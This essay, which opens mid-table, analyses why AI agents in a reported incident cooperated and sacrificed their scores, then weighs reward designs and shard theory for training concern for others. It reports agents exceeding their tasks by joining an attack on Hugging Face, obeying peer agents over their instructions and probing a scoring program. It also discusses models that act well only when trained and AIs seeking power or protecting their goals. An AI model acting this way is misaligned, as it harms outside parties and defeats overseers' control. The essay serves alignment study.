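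| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. They also relied on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that the summaries may be too charitable to the agents. METR's examples show that some agents knowingly risked their scores for others, but not how common this was.

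### Group reward or orders from peers?

One explanation for the sacrifices is that OpenAI had trained the model in groups that shared a reward. Suppose five agents have separate tasks, and each agent's reward is the total number of tasks the group completes. Agent A has a 20% chance of completing its own task, but it can give that task up to raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points. The sacrifice changes the expected total by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so a shared reward favours it. An individual reward discourages it, because A loses 0.2 in expected reward and gains nothing.

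A model that had often been in A's position might learn to make such sacrifices and keep making them when every agent had its own score. It could do so just by repeating what had worked in training, without believing that the group's results still earned it anything.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this explanation in its technical report. The company trains systems in which several agents work on the same task and communicate through a collaboration tool. It also found rare cases in which agents without this tool collaborated through other channels during training. OpenAI believes this began because the agents generalised from their multi-agent training.

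But training agents to collaborate doesn't necessarily mean giving them a shared reward, and a shared reward doesn't necessarily involve sacrifices. The Kimi developers, for example, trained only the agent that gave out the work. The evidence can be sorted as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trained agents to work together | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| This training led some agents to collaborate without permission | OpenAI's belief |
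| The agents shared a reward during training | Inference |
| Training rewarded agents for giving up their own results | Inference |
| The agents came to value their peers' results | Inference |

METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from METR's report before publication.

The main rival explanation is that the agents were following instructions from their peers. An agent that has learned to carry out whatever a coordinator assigns might treat a request on the message board the same way, and may risk its own score if asked to, regardless of who benefits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's finding that agents sometimes adopted goals from other agents, which fits this explanation.

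The two explanations make different predictions about when the agents would volunteer. If the agents had learned to raise the group's results, they should have volunteered when they thought the benefit to others was large compared with their own loss. If they had learned to follow instructions, they should have volunteered when another agent told them to, especially under pressure.

Many cases fit the second pattern. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to take risks. One recruit reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

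Other cases fit the first pattern better. Several agents volunteered to collect information about the scoring program before the coordinator took an interest in doing so. The agent that first suggested the idea later considered a more ambitious version on its own judgment. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result and would add little to what the group already knew, so it removed the script shortly before submitting its work. An agent that only followed orders, or one that put the group first regardless of the risk to itself, would have had no reason to make this calculation.

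In many other cases, both explanations fit. The agent that called its sacrifice rational had received an explicit order to go ahead, but it also compared its own prospects with the value to the team. Since recruiters gave reasons along with their orders, it is hard to tell from the records whether an agent acted on the order or the reasons.

The explanations are also compatible. If training rewards a subordinate agent for the whole team's result, the agent may learn to obey the coordinator because doing so usually raises the team's score. Its learned motive would then be obedience, even though the reward was shared. It would sacrifice itself for a useless experiment as readily as for a useful one, as long as the order looked familiar.

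The sacrifices may also come partly from training unrelated to groups. OpenAI notes in its lessons from the incident that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. A persistent agent with an impossible task might keep looking for something useful to do, and helping others may have been the only option left. That could explain why so many agents volunteered near the end of their runs, but not why agents with better prospects helped.

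Comparisons with other companies' models don't settle whether OpenAI used a shared reward. Some people who suspect it did cite a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which groups of Anthropic's own agents cooperated less smoothly than OpenAI's. But the models and tasks were different, and the training may have differed in many ways besides how it rewarded groups.

Another Anthropic result suggests that a capable model can organise itself without further training on a shared reward. Zarov and colleagues report that a team of a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents with only messaging tools divided itself into two levels while formalising mathematics, with about a dozen agents leading the rest. The same model formed no such hierarchy on a different task. Coordinators and assignments on the ExploitGym message board are therefore not strong evidence of group-rewarded training. An agent's willingness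 to lose its own score is more distinctive of such training, but the available records don't show where that willingness came from.

Training agents to collaborate probably contributed to the cooperation, especially since OpenAI believes it did in similar cases. The evidence that a shared reward taught them to sacrifice their scores is much weaker. Some agents reasoned about the benefit to others and some deferred to instructions, so a single explanation probably won't cover every case.

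### Peers and outsiders

The agents' concern rarely extended to the people they harmed. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

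A few agents did hold back. One declined to take part after recognising the attack as malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be unwanted contact.

Of the four motives compared earlier, wanting to raise the team's results could explain why the agents helped peers at outsiders' expense. So could concern for teammates alone, or a habit of doing what other agents ask. An agent that cared only about its own score would have joined the attack if it expected to benefit, but would not have helped others after its own run had ended. Concern for everyone affected would have given the agents a strong reason to stay out of Hugging Face's systems, but almost none of them stayed out.

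## Which arrangement could form a motive that values others' outcomes as such?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped their peers and harmed outsiders, so they hadn't learned concern for everyone. Judging which arrangement could teach that concern requires an account of how rewards produce motives. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began developing in 2022, is one such account. It remains unproven, but its claims are specific enough to apply to each arrangement.

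### How reinforcement could build a motive

A shard is a part of a network that becomes active in certain situations and pushes behaviour in a particular way. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, illustrates this with a baby and a lollipop. The baby happens to get the lollipop into its mouth, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward. The reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before, including one that responds to the sight of a bright red disc, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a red disc the next time it sees one. If crying later brings an adult with a lollipop, the reward strengthens the crying too, and these computations join into a larger shard for getting lollipops.

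The inborn reward is too crude to pick out which computation deserves the credit, because it detects sugar but not lollipops. It also strengthens random twitches, but these don't reliably come before sugar and never grow into anything larger. The network retains whatever it can represent that regularly precedes reward, but it can't form a shard around a concept it doesn't represent.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. The person develops a "friendship-shard", which makes them want to spend time with the friend again. But the shard could be about the friend's happiness, the friend's smile or the pleasant company. These usually occur together, so the reward strengthens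 all three.

### An AI that wants diamonds

Turner describes how a designer might single out one concept from several that occur together. In his story, the designer wants an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, a simpler goal than getting it to share human values. The AI kills everyone, but Turner still counts this as a success because his story is only about whether training can instil a chosen motive.

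The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data and by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. So it has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. The designer then rewards it for approaching a diamond. At this stage, it could earn the reward by going to diamonds, gems, shiny things or objects in general.

So the designer replaces the diamond with a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs, and penalizes the network for approaching them. Only a rule about diamonds gives the right answer every time. Since the network already has the concept of a diamond, a fairly small change is enough to connect that concept to the decision to approach.

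This has to happen early, before the AI understands how it is being trained. An AI that understood its training could want shiny things and still avoid the sapphire, so that training wouldn't remove the desire. Until then, its mistakes show which rule it is following, and training can correct them. Harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, come later, and each ends near a diamond, so the AI's planning skills develop to serve a desire it already has. Once it can reason about its own training, it protects that desire, because an AI that stopped wanting diamonds would make fewer of them.

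Turner offers this as a plausible story with invented details, and nobody has carried it out. Even in the story, the AI also comes to want power for its own sake, because power was useful in so many tasks, and has weaker desires for reward and human approval.

### What concern for others would require

Replacing the diamond with another agent's outcome gives four conditions for a motive that values that outcome as such:

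- The agent represents how things are going for the other, for example whether it is hungry or trapped.
- The other's outcome sometimes changes without a matching change in the agent's own score or the team's score.
- In those cases, reinforcement follows the other's outcome.
- All this happens before the agent can reason about its training.

If freeing a teammate always raises the team score, training can't favour an agent that values the teammate's freedom over one that values the score. Adding situations where freeing a teammate doesn't raise the score helps only if the designer rewards freeing the teammate in them. If the designer keeps rewarding the score, the agent learns to care about the score.

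Diamonds are an easier target in one respect, because an agent can see a diamond but usually has to infer how another agent is doing. What counts as a good outcome also differs between agents.

### Food for a partner

Two sets of simulations show why knowing about another's outcome is not enough without reinforcement. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents that must keep an internal energy level close to a set point, much as an animal does. Drive measures how far an agent is from that point, and the agent's reward at each step is proportional to the fall in its drive.

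In the simplest game, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. On each step, the first agent either eats or passes food to the partner. An agent whose energy is high has a 10% chance of dropping to low on any step when it doesn't eat. Drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. In two of the four versions of the game, the partner's drive also counted:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

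Suppose the agent's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing food lowers the total by half of 2.95, or about 1.47. It also carries a 10% chance of raising the agent's own drive by 2.95, an average cost of about 0.3. Passing is therefore worthwhile. Without the added term, the agent bears the cost and gets nothing for it. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times:

| Could the agent see its partner's energy? | Did the partner's drive count? | What the agent learned |
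|---|---|---|
| No | No | To pass food rarely |
| Yes | No | To pass food rarely |
| No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
| Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the partner was low |

Agents that could see their partner's need but gained nothing from meeting it left the partner hungry. When agents gained from meeting the need but couldn't see it, they learned to give food indiscriminately, which looks more like a habit than a response to the partner. The same difference between helping and not helping appeared in a corridor game and in an open field where exhausted agents couldn't move. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, reported this difference for food sharing.

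The result is less surprising than the language of empathy suggests, because the added term is a social preference with a fixed weight of 0.5, and passing food could never benefit an agent without it. But the experiment does separate knowing that someone is in need from having a reason to help, which people easily confuse.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the split in a hand-built program whose every step can be inspected. The program plans ahead and chooses the actions it predicts will leave it in the best internal state. The partner's distress enters that state with a weight of λ. In a one-step game, the program ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it to the partner when λ was higher. In a corridor, it fetched food, carried it past a hazard and handed it over, ending with less energy than if it had eaten it.

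Cutting the link to the partner's distress, or feeding it a wrong value for the partner's energy, stopped the helping. A sham cut, which left the link intact, had no effect. When the agents used energy faster, coupling still gave the program a reason to help, but no value of λ that Sanyal tried led to a rescue in the time available.

Sanyal doesn't claim that the program is altruistic, and its design suggests that it isn't. If the program could also switch off the link, it could remove the partner's distress from its own internal state without giving up any food. It would do so and eat, much like the low-empathy students in Batson's experiment who left when they could. Yoshida and Man's agents learned by trial and error, so they may have come to value a fed partner, or only to value keeping their own drive low. In neither paper could the agents escape the partner's distress without helping.

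### Running the arrangements through the conditions

In this example, agent A can free agent B from a trap, but doing so sometimes lowers A's score. The table shows A's reward under three arrangements. The shared reward is the sum of both agents' scores, and the fixed-weight reward is 0.2 times A's score plus 0.8 times B's.

| What A does | A's score | B's score | Individual reward | Shared reward | Fixed weights |
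|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees B at no cost | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Frees B at a cost of 2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Frees B at a cost of 3 | −3 | +2 | −3 | −1 | +1.0 |
| Collects points alone | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +0.4 |

Shared reward is most likely to teach agent A to pursue the team score. If A loses nothing by rescuing agent B, training can't distinguish that motive from concern for B. Adding rescues that lower A's own score makes B's outcome vary separately from the team score, but the reward follows the team score, so more varied training teaches A more clearly to pursue it. A might instead learn to value both agents' outcomes equally, which leads to the same choices.

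**Individual reward** is most likely to teach exchange. It meets two of the conditions well, since the agents' outcomes constantly differ and an agent that reciprocates has to notice how its partner is doing. But A's reward follows B's outcome only when B can give something back. If A always had the same generous partner, "B is doing well" would predict reward as reliably as "B will repay me", and A might come to care about B, as people sometimes do with business partners. With varied partners, "my partner is doing well" predicts reward less reliably, because some partners never repay. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, this variety was what produced cooperation, so the training that best teaches reciprocity also makes A less likely to care about its partners.

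Fixed weights come closest to forming such a motive. In the table, A's reward is positive for a rescue that lowers both its own score and the team's, so neither score predicts the reward. Equal weights would lose this advantage, because the reward would again be proportional to the team score. Envy or a target angle would also lose it, because either can penalise A when B gains.

The most likely wrong motive under fixed weights is to pursue something that usually accompanies others' rewards. In Cleanup, other agents get apples after someone cleans the river, so an agent may learn to pursue a clean river for its own sake and keep cleaning even after the orchard has died. Training in Cleanup wouldn't correct this, because the agent never encounters a clean river that benefits nobody. The language model that Tennant and colleagues trained on both players' points may have learned a similar wrong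 motive, since it kept cooperating in a game where that lowered the total.

**Reward weights set by selection** would most likely teach an agent to favour its own group. Selection can produce a reward that tracks others' outcomes as closely as a designer's would. But it keeps such a reward only where the benefits reach copies of the same reward function, so a reward for helping outsiders tends to disappear. An agent trained this way might value its group members' outcomes for their own sake, which would be an other-regarding motive with a narrow scope. In the version by Wang and colleagues where all five players shared a reward network, the group included everyone present, so any favouritism towards it would appear only if the agents met an outsider.

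Whether and when an agent starts reasoning about its training depends more on the agent than on the reward arrangement. The small networks in the apple games never start, but a language model may already be doing so before its first reward.

### Why evolution might have produced real concern

Humans are the most familiar example of agents that seem to care about others, and natural selection shaped the rewards they learn from. In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that evolution probably gave people some desires that are ultimately about others. According to a review in the London Review of Books, they expected natural selection to favour a desire for others' welfare that doesn't depend on being repaid or getting a warm feeling.

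Their best-known argument compares how reliably two kinds of parent would help a child. A caring parent sees that the child needs help and wants to help. A parent who wants only to feel good will help only if the child's distress is unpleasant to them and they believe that helping will relieve the feeling. If each of these two conditions holds 95% of the time, the selfish parent helps in about 90% of the cases where the caring one would. Over many generations, that difference could favour the caring parent, as long as caring minds had arisen for selection to act on and needed no more resources than selfish ones.

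In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich finds none of their arguments convincing, though he thinks the strongest raises deep questions about how human motivation is built. Evolution could have made an egoist's belief that helping relieves distress automatic and immune to ordinary evidence, much as a visual illusion persists after people learn that it is one. Because this extra link would always hold, a selfish parent would be as reliable as an altruistic one.

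*Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, a reply by the philosopher Armin Schulz, maintains that the case for altruism is still compelling. *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2016) raises the possibility that people have altruistic desires that evolution doesn't explain. The dispute is unresolved, so the human case can't simply be taken as proof that selection produces concern for others.

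Both sides of the argument apply to trained agents. A network that responds directly to a trapped partner needs fewer steps than one that predicts a reward for freeing it. But when a designer's formula rewards every rescue, a reward-seeking agent could rely completely on the link between helping and reward, as Stich's egoist relies on an unshakeable belief.

### Innate drives and learned desires

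In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, proposes how human concern might work. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and an older part that contains inborn reactions and rewards. In his account, faces, voices and movement trigger a signal in the older part that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Through learning, just thinking of the person comes to trigger the same signal.

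The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the learning part produces at that moment probably reflects what the other person seems to feel. The older part can turn that feeling into a reward. A friend's pleasure then feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while the reverse is true for an enemy. Byrnes is confident that the brain is divided this way but much less confident about this circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified.

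*Social drives 1* (2025) calls the part that applies to friends "Sympathy Reward". It works much like a social preference with a weight that can change, and it trains desires as shard theory describes. A concept that was active just before the reward becomes attractive as an end in itself, so a person can come to want a friend to be well, rather than only enjoying the friend's happiness.

In Byrnes's account, people also learn from the inborn reward to avoid sympathy. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant, looking away brings relief, and so does deciding that the friend is unimportant, is doing fine or is an enemy. These are the human counterparts of switching off the link in Sanyal's program. Byrnes thinks people often keep looking partly because of a separate drive to be liked and admired. If he is right, even human concern for others, the one working example, depends on several motives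 that support each other.

Some writers hope that empathy might need no special reward. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* points out that a network may represent "I am eating" and "she is eating" in similar ways. If it has learned to predict reward when it eats, it may also predict some reward when someone else eats.

A comment on the post objects that further learning would remove the effect. Suppose eating chocolate brings a reward of 10, and watching someone else eat it at first produces an expectation of 2. No reward arrives, so the expectation falls. If it falls by a tenth each time, only about 0.24 remains after 20 occasions. Byrnes makes the same case in *Against empathy-by-default*. The overlap might start concern for others, but the concern will last only if the reward depends on the other's outcome.

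Byrnes and Turner differ on how long reward must keep following a desire for the desire to last. Byrnes thinks the brain never stops learning, so a desire disappears once it no longer predicts reward. Turner thinks that if a desire forms early enough, the agent can later act to protect it. Designers can also preserve a desire by stopping training, but the right moment is hard to find, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. As he explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an agent that trains for too long learns to exploit every flaw in its reward, while one that stops too soon may have learned the wrong thing.

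### Doubts about shard theory

Shard theory is hard to test because it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. If an agent helps a trapped partner, a supporter can say that it formed a rescue shard, and if it doesn't help, that some other shard was stronger. In an overview of the theory, Udell admits that it doesn't explain why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, and says that it will probably turn out to be wrong.

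The theory also requires training to affect motives predictably, but its effects may depend too much on chance. Small networks that start from different random settings can learn different internal solutions to the same arithmetic task. Two agents trained with the same reward and scenes might likewise form different motives while behaving alike. Supporters accept that values depend on the path training takes, but believe designers can learn to steer that path.

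Another difficulty is that many human values are partly heritable, which suggests that genes contribute more than a taste for sugar and a few similar rewards. Some people also never develop much concern for others, despite growing up with much the same feedback as everyone else. Byrnes's account fits this evidence more easily, because people with different inborn social drives would learn different things from the same experiences. But nobody knows exactly what those drives are, so designers can't copy them.

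If capable agents come to pursue reward itself, even a reward that perfectly tracks others' outcomes might produce an agent that helps only as long as helping is rewarded.

The four conditions depend only partly on the details of shard theory. Under any account, an agent can't value another's outcome if it can't represent it, and scenes in which two motives lead to the same choices give training no basis for favouring either one. Shard theory adds the optimistic claim that meeting the conditions will usually be enough.

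### From similar agents to humans

Agents that learn to care about each other might not care about people. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argues that human kindness depends on many quirks of human minds. Different quirks could produce something that people wouldn't recognise as kindness, or something that fails under conditions nobody thought to guard against.

Yoshida and Man's last experiment shows how much similarity between agents can matter. The agents could no longer read a partner's energy directly and had to infer it from the partner's outward expression. Each agent learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied that link to the partner. In the corridor game, pairs lasted an average of 2,812 steps when the agent had learned the link and its reward depended on the partner's inferred energy, 1,182 when it hadn't learned the link, and 342 when it had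 learned the link but the partner's state didn't affect its reward.

The method worked because the experimenters gave both agents identical ways of expressing their energy. If such an agent goes still when it is starving, it might mistake a sleeping person for a starving one and wake them up to feed them. It would have the right kind of concern but be mistaken about how the person was doing.

A language model has read a great deal about what people want, fear and regret, so it doesn't have to assume that they resemble it. But this knowledge isn't enough to make it value their outcomes, just as seeing a partner's energy wasn't enough for Yoshida and Man's agents. If rewards during training followed only the outcomes of other AI systems, the resulting motive could be concern for AI systems, for teammates or for anyone who can be hurt. Training would favour concern for anyone who can be hurt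 only if it included humans and other outsiders whose outcomes affected the reward.

### The design that comes closest

The best candidate is a reward with fixed weights, with most of the weight on each recipient's outcome and a little on the agent's. Training would start from a pretrained model that already has concepts of people being hungry, trapped or disappointed. The recipients would range from copies of the agent to simulated people with quite different wants, and would include some who can't repay help and some on an opposing team. The simulator would calculate the reward from what actually happened to the recipient, so the agent couldn't avoid a penalty by looking away.

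The designer would then vary the scenes as in the diamond story. In the scenes below, each recipient has a light that normally shows when it is well:

| What the agent does | Team score | Recipient's light | Recipient's outcome | Reward for the recipient's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees a teammate who then earns points | Rises | Comes on | Better | Positive |
| Frees a teammate who can earn nothing more | Same | Comes on | Better | Positive |
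| Traps a teammate to gain points | Rises | Goes off | Worse | Negative |
| Rewires the light of a trapped teammate | Same | Comes on | Same | None |
| Frees an opponent | Falls | Comes on | Better | Positive |
| Collects points alone | Rises | Same | Same | None |

An agent that pursues the team score gets most of these scenes wrong. One that wants the lights on fails only the fourth, so that scene has to appear often. One that favours its own side fails the fifth. An agent that wants the reward itself would get every scene right, so the table doesn't rule it out. The designer could add episodes in which the agent has been led to expect no reward for helping, and reward it if it helps anyway. Training would then strengthen concern for the recipient in episodes where an agent that wanted only reward had no reason to help. This could work for a while, but a capable agent would eventually learn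 that helping is rewarded even when it has been led to expect otherwise.

The design's most serious weakness is that two of its conditions are hard to meet together. A model learns about human welfare from human text, which also describes how developers train AI models. By the time the model has the concept of someone else's good, it may also be able to recognise when it is being trained and behave well only then. Developers could remove writing about AI training from the data, but some would probably remain, and a capable model might work out the rest.

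Another weakness is that no formula measures how a real person's life is going, whereas a simulator can record whether a character is free. If people rate the agent's help instead, the reward depends on what the raters believe, and the agent could learn to please or mislead them. Later training for other purposes might also weaken the agent's concern for others, particularly if it rewards results that come at someone's expense.

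Even if the concern lasted, it could take a form that people wouldn't want. Byrnes notes that sympathy alone pushes people to make others feel better against their wishes, for example by slipping them a mood-lifting drug. A reward based on how recipients feel would push an agent the same way, so the outcomes in training would have to include whether recipients got what they had chosen. The agent in Turner's story wanted power as well as diamonds, because power was useful in training. An agent that cared about people could also come to want power, and might take control of their lives to look after them.
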